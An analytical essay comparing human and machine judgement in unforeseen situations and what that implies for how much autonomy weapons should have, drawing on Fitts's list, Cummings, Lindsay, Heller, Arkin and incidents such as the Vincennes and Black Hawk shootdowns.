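# Human and machine judgement in unforeseen situations, and how much autonomy to give weapons

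## What is being compared, and which weapons it concerns

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. Critics often argue against them by comparing people with machines. People, they say, notice when something is out of place and cope with events that nobody planned for, while machines do well only in the conditions their designers had in mind. War is full of unplanned events, partly because each side tries to surprise the other, and a weapon's mistake can kill before anyone can correct it. The critics conclude that a person should make the decision to attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings, 2017) makes the narrower claim that computers can outdo people at some tasks of skill and rule-following, but people remain superior where a task needs judgement under significant uncertainty.

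Governments are making decisions that depend on whether this is true. In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, described the command as a response to a procurement system that lags behind the technology. Two months later, the officials in charge set near-term deadlines for the project, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

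### Fitts's list

The comparison between people and machines comes from air traffic control. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how to manage heavier air traffic in the future. He and nine co-authors had to advise which jobs should go to people and which to machines, so they drew up eleven statements about what each did better. Engineers still cite the list, and *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) traces its influence through sixty years of research.

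| Ability | Ahead in 1951 | Ahead now |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | People | Machines |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | Machines, in many tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | Disputed |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | People | Machines |
| Reasoning from particular cases to a general rule | People | Disputed |
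| Exercising judgement | People | Disputed |
| Responding fast, and applying force smoothly | Machines | Machines |
| Doing repetitive, routine work | Machines | Machines |
| Holding information briefly, then erasing it | Machines | Machines |
| Reasoning deductively, including calculation | Machines | Machines |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | Machines |

The evidence behind the last column is uneven. For *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) surveyed opinion by asking 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents in 103 countries to vote on all eleven statements. The voters put machines ahead on detection, perception and long-term memory, where the 1951 list had favoured humans. For actual performance, de Winter and Dodou pointed to computers that by 2011 could, under certain circumstances, beat people at face recognition, lip-reading, chess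 and general-knowledge questions. They also counted machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning, which Fitts and his colleagues had thought no machine could do.

Judgement is harder to score. Statistical formulas were already competing with expert judgement when de Winter and Dodou wrote, and BMJ Digital Health & AI's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes AI systems that do better at complex medical reasoning on their own than people who have access to them. Such studies test reasoning in isolation, as a licensing examination does, and leave out most of what happens in a clinic. Part of a soldier's judgement goes untested in the same way.

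That leaves improvisation, on which the modern claim relies heavily. A typical example is *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024), a work on sharing tasks between people and machines. It concedes that machines have taken over some traditional human advantages, but assumes that human intuition is irreplaceable in complex, changing and unstructured work.

The 1951 report already warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build, and in 1962 Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that if psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a task, engineers could write the method down and build a machine to follow it. A list of things people do better is then only a list of things nobody has yet described. Machine learning has since weakened the case for human advantage further, because engineers can now build a machine for a task they cannot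 describe if they have enough examples of it.

Other critics object to comparing people and machines at all. De Winter and Dodou, who defend the list, report the view of the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods that people and computers have no fixed strengths and weaknesses, because automating one part of a job changes the part left to the person, often in ways the designers did not anticipate. This is a strong objection in the case of weapons. A gunner who aims and fires is doing a different job from one who watches a machine do so, and evidence about one job may not apply to the other.

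### Noticing, diagnosing and choosing

"Handling the unforeseen" runs together three abilities that a person or a machine can have in very different measure.

One is noticing that something is wrong. A convoy driver turns into a market street that is normally crowded in the morning and finds it empty. The empty street is an anomaly, an observation that does not fit the pattern the driver has learned. The driver can notice it without any idea of the cause.

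Working out what is wrong takes different knowledge from noticing that something is wrong. For example, a warship's crew may be tracking an aircraft that is flying towards them and not answering the radio. They have already noticed something unusual, but they need to know whether the radio has failed, the pilot is lost or an attack has begun.

Then someone has to choose what to do. A drone operator may be about to strike a lorry when several children climb into the back. The change is obvious and needs no explanation, but the operator must still decide whether to wait, follow the lorry or give up the attack.

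Engineers use much the same division when they design automation. Cummings describes a loop of perception, cognition and action. De Winter and Dodou note that designers can automate the gathering of information, its analysis, the decision and the action to different degrees. So a machine might be better than a person at perceiving a situation but worse at deciding what to do, or the reverse.

How much each ability matters also depends on the weapon. For an attacking weapon, noticing that something is wrong may be enough, because holding fire is an acceptable response to most surprises. The US policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires a system that cannot complete an attack as its commander intended to break it off or ask an operator. That safeguard works only if the system detects the problem. When a missile is approaching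 a ship, holding fire may mean losing the ship, so the crew or the machine must also diagnose the situation correctly.

### How a trained system learns, and where it fails

Some weapons follow rules that an engineer wrote out: if an object approaches faster than a set speed, fire. A trained system gets its rule from examples instead. Suppose engineers want to recognise vehicles from the air. They collect many thousands of pictures and label each one "tank", "lorry" or "bus". The recogniser is a very long formula containing millions of adjustable numbers. A computer runs a picture through the formula, compares the answer with the label, nudges every number slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this until the errors stop falling. In symbols, training looks for the numbers θ that minimise the average error

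(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, f the formula, L the penalty for a wrong answer and n the number of pictures. The engineers then test the system on pictures they held back.

The test score is a fair estimate of how well the system will do on new pictures from the same source, but it guarantees nothing about pictures from a different source. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. The pictures may change because snow has fallen or the enemy has repainted its vehicles. The proportions may change, as when a recogniser trained at an army range is used in a city where nearly every lorry is civilian. Or the meaning of a picture may change, as when pick-up trucks that used to carry vegetables begin to carry rocket launchers.

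A good test score can hide a system's failure in conditions that were rare in the test. If 20 of 10,000 test pictures show snow, a system that gets those 20 wrong and all the others right scores 99.8 per cent. The same system would score zero in a winter campaign where every picture showed snow.

Such a system may also give no sign of trouble. Many recognisers divide a total score of one among their labels and have no label for "none of these". If the labels are tank, lorry and bus, the score for a carnival float must be split among those three, and "tank" can receive nearly all of it. Engineers can add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, but they have to anticipate the need for one.

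Distribution shift is a change in a system's surroundings, while brittleness describes how the system responds to it. A brittle system fails sharply when conditions move slightly outside those it was built for, whereas a robust one gets gradually worse. Cummings considered the data-driven algorithms of 2017 inherently brittle, with no guarantee that they would detect a new event, or even one slightly different from those in their previous data. That judgement doesn't establish how brittle the systems of 2026 are, and how steeply a given system's performance falls has to be measured. Distribution shift affects people too, and a gunner who trained in the desert will make mistakes when deployed to a forest. To claim that humans are superior, one need only show that the gunner's performance falls less steeply than the machine's.

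### Rare events and unforeseen ones

An event can be rare and still be foreseen. Engine fires are rare, but aircraft designers expect them, and when the warning light comes on, the pilot steadies the aircraft and looks up the procedure in the manual. Weapon designers likewise expect jamming, decoys and broken sensors. They can write a rule for each, or stage the event a few hundred times and add the recordings to the training data. In principle, a machine can match or beat a person at handling foreseen events, since it can store the procedure and run it in a fraction of a second.

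An unforeseen situation is one that the designers did not plan for and the training data did not cover. Cummings's example is US Airways Flight 1549, which hit birds after take-off from New York in 2009 and lost power in both engines. The captain had to judge whether the aircraft could reach an airport, decided it could not, and landed on the Hudson River. All 155 people aboard survived. The situation was only partly unforeseen, since bird strikes and engine failures were both familiar, but no procedure settled the particular choice the captain faced.

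Evidence about how people or machines handle unforeseen situations is scarce because a tester who writes a scenario has already foreseen it. The best a tester can do is keep the scenario secret from the people who build and operate the system. An enemy has the same incentive to hide its plans from them and far more at stake, so a weapon may perform better in peacetime trials than in war.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

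Under the US definition, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets" without further action from its operator. The definition depends on what the operator has to do rather than how sophisticated the technology is, so a crude device can qualify while a very advanced aircraft does not.

Three phrases describe the person's place:

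- **Human in the loop:** the weapon attacks only after a person approves each target.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself and nobody is supervising it.

The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" only for weapons with the human out of the loop. Weapons with a human on the loop still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, because they attack without anyone's approval. The Department of Defense calls them "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems".

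A ship's close-in defence gun is a good example of a weapon with a human on the loop. Its radar picks up an incoming missile, its computer works out where the missile will be, and the gun fires without an order for that particular shot. The crew switch the system on and can switch it off. A missile flying at about the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in roughly half a minute, which leaves little time for a person to approve a shot.

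A remotely piloted drone has a human in the loop. A pilot on the ground flies it over a radio link, studies the video and decides on each shot. Even if the drone can hold its own course and land itself, it is not an autonomous weapon.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area and then dives onto a target. It may or may not count as an autonomous weapon under the US definition. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical*, the definition excludes a munition that waits for the right moment to hit a target a person has already designated. If the operator instead launches it to search for radar transmitters and hit any it finds, the munition selects the target and the definition applies. The two versions can look identical from outside and may differ only in software.

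The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition. The US wording is close to those of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls it the predominant view, broad enough to include mundane systems that are decades old. Britain's Ministry of Defence used a much stricter definition in 2011, quoted in Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction". No defence gun would meet that requirement, so a government using the British definition could truthfully deny having autonomous weapons even if its ships carried guns that count as autonomous under the US one. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Problem Defining Autonomous Weapons*, questions the US wording, asking whether "select"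 means anything more than "detect". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a revision of the whole directive.

Officials also use the phrases loosely. The Pentagon said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. Its own directive allows weapons that fire without a human approving each target, so the statement can be true only if "in the loop" includes the person who switches the weapon on.

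A weapon's place in this scheme can change during a single flight. A former Pentagon official argued in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine proves armies need AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. When jamming cuts the link, a drone can turn back, crash or carry on alone. If it can carry on and pick a target by itself, the pilot who was in the loop at take-off is no longer in the loop when the drone attacks.

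## The case that people judge better under uncertainty

A drone that loses its radio link and carries on alone has to make the decisions its pilot would have made. Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued in 2017 that machines were not ready for that. She sorted tasks by how much uncertainty they involved, and used this to predict where machines would do well and where they would begin to fail.

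### Four levels of reasoning

The lowest level of Cummings's scheme is skills, actions that become automatic with training and follow within seconds of whatever prompts them. Student pilots spend most of their time learning to read dials and adjust the controls until the aircraft does what they intend. An autopilot does the same job with equations, repeatedly measuring and correcting the gap between the aircraft's actual and intended states. Skills are the easiest tasks to automate, provided the sensors are good.

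Rules are stored procedures, such as checklists, and their if-then form suits computers well. For example, the Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, follows a rule to land itself when it loses communications. Problems arise when the rules don't cover a situation, or when several faults occur together and someone has to work out which procedure applies.

When no rule fits, people rely on knowledge. They can use mental models, internal pictures of how things work built up over time, to imagine where each possible action would lead. Cummings treats Flight 1549 as an example of this kind of reasoning, because its captain, Chesley Sullenberger, ran through the options in his head before he chose to land on the river. Cummings noted that no autopilot could have responded this way in 2009 or in 2017.

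Expertise, the highest level, adds intuition to knowledge. Under pressure, experts assess the situation quickly and act, because comparing every possible plan would take too long. Cummings gives weapons release as an example of when people need this ability.

Some attacks require much less judgement under uncertainty than others. Many countries own missiles that can hit a fixed target on a military base. A drone hunting one man has to establish from live pictures that it has found him and that its weapon will kill no bystanders. Cummings said in 2017 that a drone could not do this.

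The three lower levels come from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. According to *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), he worked at an atomic energy laboratory, where he designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians find faults in electronic circuits. In *Skills, rules, and knowledge; signals, signs, and symbols* (1983), Rasmussen wanted a model of how people perform in both routine work and unfamiliar conditions. His levels differ in how a person uses information. An operator who keeps a needle on its mark is using the reading as a signal. An operator who starts the shutdown procedure when the needle enters the red zone is using the reading as a sign. An operator who tries to work out what kind of leak could produce the reading is using it as a symbol.

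Rasmussen's model described people and did not rank them above machines. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen even made it a goal of good design not to force operators to work at a higher level than their task demands. Cummings turned the model into a guide for dividing work between people and computers. In *Man versus machine or man + machine?* (2014), she added expertise and uncertainty to it and named skills as the best candidates for automation.

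Applied to weapons, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. War produces situations that no data set covers.
2. A system that learned from data cannot be relied on in those situations.
3. People can reason about them from a general understanding of the world.
4. People should therefore make the decisions that arise in them.

Cummings does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons. She expects armed drones and package-delivery drones to have similar guidance systems, so a ban on one could affect the other.

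### How far war outruns the data

The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2023) points out in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that most of the impressive AI systems come from commerce, where institutions keep the world orderly. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and bills because maps follow a common standard, the company has records of many earlier trips, and laws and contracts make people's behaviour fairly predictable. Armies at war have much less of this to rely on, since their opponents lie and break agreements, and no higher authority can stop them.

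Lindsay checks war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell listed in 2017 as favouring machine learning. They include large sets of examples, clear goals with clear feedback, and a task that doesn't change quickly. He finds that war easily meets only one of the eight, tolerance for error, though armies can tolerate little error in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation.

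His precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American project of the 1980s to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its computing panel and published his objections in 1985. He argued that the software would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing the properties of either before the battle, and that nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Armed forces usually correct such software in the field, and Parnas described programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to do it. A missile war would last only 30 to 90 minutes, leaving no time for such corrections.

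An intelligent enemy makes the data worse on purpose. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, expect that once a machine becomes good at solving a military problem, the enemy will "change the problem". It may adopt tactics missing from the training data, or tamper with the data itself.

These are good reasons to expect surprises, but data can still guide some decisions in war. Every tank appears against a background that was not in the training pictures, and a decent recogniser can still identify it because the background does not change the right answer. The premise requires situations that are new in a way that matters to the decision. Lindsay accepts that armies also create order through doctrine and standard procedures, and that automated weapons already work in some well-defined kinds of combat. A ship defending itself against missiles on the open sea is in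 a more orderly setting than an infantry patrol in a town.

### Trained systems outside their data

In 2020 Cummings returned to the subject in an essay for *Policy Roundtable*, by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues. She showed a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in a 3D simulator, first in normal positions and then in unusual ones, which an image-recognition program variously classified as a punchbag, a parachute and a bobsleigh. The example is relevant to war because explosions leave vehicles lying at odd angles. However, the pictures were chosen to illustrate the weakness, so they don't show how often it occurs.

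Several technical examples in Cummings's 2017 paper are out of date, and some were already ageing when it appeared. She cited a 2012 program that named objects correctly 15.8 per cent of the time when choosing among some 22,000 categories, and others that reached 60 to 70 per cent with 1,000. By 2015 the best programs had the right answer among their first five guesses more than 95 per cent of the time on the standard 1,000-category test. She also wrote that the programs needed ten million labelled pictures, whereas people learn from far fewer. But the 2012 program learned its basic features from unlabelled pictures, and the paper describing it has "unsupervised learning" in its title.

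Her example of a supposedly intelligent computer was Watson, the IBM machine that won a television quiz. She described it as searching databases and producing formulaic answers. Watson is a poor guide to current AI. By 2023 Lindsay could list programs that wrote screenplays and debugged software. Horowitz and colleagues repeat the complaint that engineers had to train a new version of the game-playing program AlphaZero for each game. That complaint is also dated, because one language model now does many jobs that once needed separate systems. Cummings wrote in the same collection that no company had managed sustained driving without a safety driver, but within months Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

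In 2017 Cummings wrote that no operational system showed an independent capacity for reasoning at the levels of knowledge and expertise, and that almost all military drones needed a great deal of human help to carry out their missions. Autonomous drones have since killed people. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in Ukraine in 2024, probably the first such deaths. AI identified the targets, and the drones' maker said that everything in the selected area would die. This does not refute Cummings, because a drone needs little of the reasoning she thought machines lacked if everyone in an area counts as a target.

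In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) describes a later attack, on 6 July 2026, in which Russia sent drones that were beyond their operators' control to attack fuel canisters near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded, killing three civilians who were running for shelter. On Moffett's account the drone failed at flying, which is a skill, the level that Cummings thought easiest to automate. The attack is therefore a less clear case of a machine failing in the disorder of war than it first appears. People also chose to treat all fuel canisters as targets, which Moffett thinks was probably a war crime.

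So the newer evidence neither confirms nor refutes the second premise. Since soldiers also make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, the premise supports her conclusion only if machines fail more often than people do, or in worse ways.

### People reasoning from understanding

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, James Johnson (2022) describes how people faced with something new are supposed to be better than machines at looking for the explanation that best fits what they see, examining their own thinking, and using rules of thumb drawn from experience. He admits that these shortcuts also produce biases and blind spots.

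Flight 1549 shows that a person can do this well, but not how often people do. Sullenberger had about three and a half minutes between the bird strike and the river. US accident investigators later had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. Some who turned back immediately reached a runway, but a pilot who first waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened, did not. The time people take to think was therefore part of the difficulty. The avionics company Garmin now sells a function for light aircraft, Smart Glide, that picks an airport within gliding range after an engine failure and steers towards it, leaving the landing to the pilot. It automates part of the problem Sullenberger had to solve, though not the choice between a runway and a river.

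Reasoning from a mental model also works only if the model is right. Cummings's own slides for a 2017 talk, *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?*, report that twenty Boeing 737 pilots were asked, with no emergency to distract them, to name the three ways to disengage approach mode, the automation setting that guides the aircraft towards the runway. Seven pilots could not name any and only three named them all. Fourteen named a method that does not exist.

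The most candid evidence comes from Ramos (2026), who wants to keep people in charge. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, he describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, in August 2009. Twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

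Ramos still thinks that people should make such decisions. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but not in close combat on the ground. A child crouching beside a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer intent from context and social cues, while a computer compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He would welcome AI as an adviser, and says that a system that flagged contradictions between sensor feeds might have changed the outcome in 2009.

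His story only weakly supports the third premise. Experienced soldiers with several sources of information and a good understanding of their situation all agreed on the wrong answer. They failed at recognition, a task at which machines have improved a great deal. But a machine given the same intercepts and reports might also have fired, so the incident doesn't show that Ramos should have handed the decision to one. He recalls telling his commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were his. That is a reason to want a person in charge even if the person is no more accurate than a machine, but it is separate from the argument about uncertainty.

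### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay would still want people involved even if machines became better than people at recognising what is in front of them, because they separate prediction from judgement. They define prediction as filling in missing information from available information, which covers recognising a face as well as forecasting the weather. Judgement is deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. In Lindsay's example, a forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you dislike carrying one.

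Goldfarb and Lindsay take their argument from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter to go with it. Likewise, machine learning has made predictions easy to produce, so armies will make far more of them, and somebody will need to decide what to do about each one. They conclude that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, express the idea as a choice between a safe action, which has the same payoff whatever the facts turn out to be, and a risky one whose payoff depends on them. Judgement is the work of determining the payoffs. A weapon that finds a lorry faces a choice of roughly this kind. Let p be the probability that the lorry carries a rocket launcher, B the value of destroying the launcher, and C the harm done if the lorry turns out to be carrying a family.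 If holding fire counts as zero, attacking is worthwhile only when

pB − (1 − p)C > 0, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

A commander who thinks the harm would be four times as great as the benefit should attack only if p is above 80 per cent, and one who thinks it would be twenty times as great should attack only if p is just over 95 per cent or higher. If the recogniser reports 90 per cent to both, the first attacks and the second holds fire. A more accurate recogniser would not show which of them has valued the family's lives correctly.

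Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to be most useful where data are plentiful and the judgement is clear:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

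They place the danger from autonomous weapons in the top right-hand corner. There, the commander has given the weapon a definite goal, but the data are poor, so it may fire on civilians or on its own side.

Cummings and Ramos use "judgement" more broadly than Goldfarb and Lindsay do. Ramos counts working out whether the crouching child is playing or planting a bomb as judgement, but Goldfarb and Lindsay would call it prediction. The difference affects how long the case for human control can last. Better machines could end a human lead in prediction, but somebody must still decide how much risk to civilians a target justifies.

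That person does not have to be present at each attack. Goldfarb and Lindsay acknowledge that if people can specify their judgement in advance, a machine can apply it to many cases. The cautious commander could set a threshold of 95 per cent before launch and leave the weapon to apply it. But they argue that many situations are too varied for this. In medicine, they note, some diagnoses point to one clear treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression depends on the patient. Likewise, what counts as acceptable harm may change with the local politics of a district or the purpose of an operation.

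Another difficulty for Goldfarb and Lindsay's view is that a machine with enough records of a commander's past decisions could learn to estimate what the commander would decide in a new case. That would be a prediction by their own definition. It would probably be least reliable in the unusual cases that matter most here, but it means the line between prediction and judgement is not a fixed boundary between machines' work and people's work.

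### A permanent limit or a temporary one

People who think humans should decide disagree about how long that will remain true. Cummings thought computers' limits were temporary, writing that expert reasoning was beyond them "for now" and that it would be many years before AI approached human intelligence in highly uncertain settings. The AI company Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is likewise based on the reliability of today's systems. Anyone who objects on these grounds has to reconsider as machines improve.

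Ramos considers the limit permanent, at least for close combat on the ground. He thinks that AI produces probabilities without understanding anything, so he rejects the view of former Google head Eric Schmidt and others that more data and computing power will overcome the limit. Johnson similarly calls misclassified data, vulnerability to manipulation and erratic behaviour in new situations structural problems, "not bugs that can be patched".

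This is a lot to infer from how a machine works. A system that only turns pixels into probabilities might still tell a broom from a rifle more often than a tired soldier. If Ramos and Johnson mean that machines will always make more mistakes, tests could prove them wrong. They may instead mean that machines will never truly understand what they see. No test result could settle that, but a lack of understanding would not by itself show that machines make more mistakes.

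Lindsay has a better reason to expect the problem to last, because his argument rests on the nature of war and would apply to much more capable machines. Opponents will always have an incentive to act in ways the software wasn't built to handle. He predicts that the future of military AI will resemble its past, with war at machine speed always ten years away. But opponents also try to surprise people, and they can study a platoon's behaviour as well as a drone's. People will keep the advantage only if they adapt to surprises faster than machines do. Lindsay's evidence for this is that soldiers and programmers constantly repair and modify their systems in the field. However, they could do much of that work between missions and still let the weapon choose its own targets in flight.

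## The case that machines will do better than soldiers

Supporters of autonomous weapons can accept most of what critics say about machines and still reject their conclusion, because they think the critics are wrong about people. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions and reliably does what he decides to do.

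Heller judges machines and soldiers by how well they comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war. One of these rules, the principle of distinction, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. Critics say that following it requires understanding people's intentions. Heller replies that the law depends mostly on what people visibly wear and do. A soldier may attack an enemy in uniform and must spare one who raises his hands, whatever either enemy is thinking. Machines are increasingly good at recognising uniforms and white flags.

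Heller admits that some situations demand more. Human Rights Watch imagines a frightened mother running towards her children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A person could recognise her fear and the children's game. Heller keeps the scene but makes the soldier a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and recently saw a friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. He has to read the mother's face, see that the boys are playing, conclude that they are not fighters, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. Someone who gets each step right nine times in ten will get all four right only about two times in three.

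### Fear, fatigue, anger and expectation

Heller supports this view with decades of psychological research. In one experiment on fear, police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who either held a gun or were surrendering. When the experimenters made the officers anxious, their error rate almost doubled, to nearly 20 per cent. In research on sleep loss, performance on a task involving decisions and short-term memory fell by a quarter for each day without sleep. Among severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Angry soldiers notice less of what is around them and are more likely to ignore new information.

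People also tend to see what they expect. When two psychologists asked students to identify objects in other people's hands as quickly as possible, students holding a gun were more likely to see guns. In August 2021, American forces in Kabul were expecting a suicide attack using a particular make and model of car. They found a matching car, discounted signs that it was harmless, and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Training offers little protection against this bias. In a simulation of a ship's air-defence room, experienced officers favoured evidence for their own conclusions just as trainees did.

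These results show that people perform worse under strain, but they don't show that machines perform better. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody had systematically compared soldiers with machines. They also report that friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. These figures are high partly because Iraq inflicted so few losses, and they don't measure how often soldiers who fired had chosen the wrong target.

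Many of the experiments also required a decision within moments. A drone crew that can watch a house for hours works in easier conditions and may make fewer mistakes. Heller argues that people decide better before a battle than during it, so they should choose the targets in advance and leave the attack to the machine. But the same evidence supports having a person approve any attack that can wait.

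### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and combat computer system. Their findings, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), differ sharply from what the ship reported after the attack:

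| | Ship's report | Data tapes at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signal | Military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters | No military code |

The first mistake was an operator's announcement that the aircraft was an F-14. He had sent it an electronic query and received a military code in return, but his equipment did not automatically follow a moving aircraft, so the code may have come from a military plane still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor who relayed information about contacts then repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. The senior air-defence officer's console also showed it climbing, but he passed the warning to the captain without checking it. Another officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial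 flight. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him, and later gave the order to fire.

Medical advisers to the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are convinced that they know what is happening reject data that doesn't fit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially repeated the mistake publicly, saying that the plane had been diving.

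This is probably the best case for Heller's side. The crew misread correct sensor data, and Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer system. But the captain of the nearby frigate *Sides* noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* pointed out that at least one other ship had the same information and interpreted it correctly. The *Vincennes* case therefore shows that a crew in the middle of a fight can badly misread data that people elsewhere may still read correctly.

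It is also not clear that a machine would have held fire. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. He thought the correct altitude would probably not have been decisive, since the aircraft was flying straight at the ship from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. But General George Crist, the head of the US command for the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, a machine that read the altitude correctly could still have fired, provided its designers had programmed it to treat the aircraft's course, origin and failure to respond as signs of an attack.

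The system's designers were also partly responsible for the crew's failure. The large screens the captain and his staff watched could not show altitude in real time. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the American armed forces usually consult the operators of such software too late to change its basic design, which sets crews up to fail. A better display might have prevented the mistake while still leaving the decision to the captain.

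### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

Six years later, American fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two F-15 pilots saw a pair of helicopters, mistook them for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. They were US Army Black Hawks carrying American, French, British and Turkish commanders as well as Kurdish personnel. All 26 people aboard died.

Cummings (2019), in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, explains that someone aboard an American radar plane supporting the patrol had the information that could have saved them. That person had given the Black Hawks permission to enter the zone, but the crew failed to pass this on to the colleague who was talking to the F-15 pilots. The pilots also misjudged what they saw. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown.

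A computer could have matched the permission to the helicopters' radar tracks instantly. It could also have sent the result to the pilots, so the benefit does not depend on letting a weapon choose its own targets. Without that information, an autonomous fighter would have been no better informed than the pilots. Cummings describes people as very error-prone in such encounters, but still classed this one among those for which autonomous weapons were not yet ready.

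### A weapon with no life to protect

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots have an advantage no soldier can match, because they do not need to protect themselves. A soldier who is unsure whether an approaching stranger is armed may die if he waits to find out. A robot can hold its fire, gather more information and, if necessary, let the enemy destroy it.

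Extending the example of the lorry shows how much this could matter. Let p be the probability that the stranger is an attacker, B the benefit of stopping an attack and C the harm of killing an innocent person. Now add D, the loss if the stranger attacks and the soldier has held his fire. Shooting is worth pB − (1 − p)C and waiting is worth −pD, so shooting is the better choice only when

p > C / (B + C + D)

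If C is twenty times B, a robot with nothing to lose should require just over 95 per cent certainty before it shoots. For a soldier who values his own life as highly as the stranger's, D equals C and the threshold drops to 49 per cent. This difference is also the best answer to the problem of the toy guns. A machine may be unable to read the mother's face, but because it has nothing to lose, it can wait to see whether the boys really shoot.

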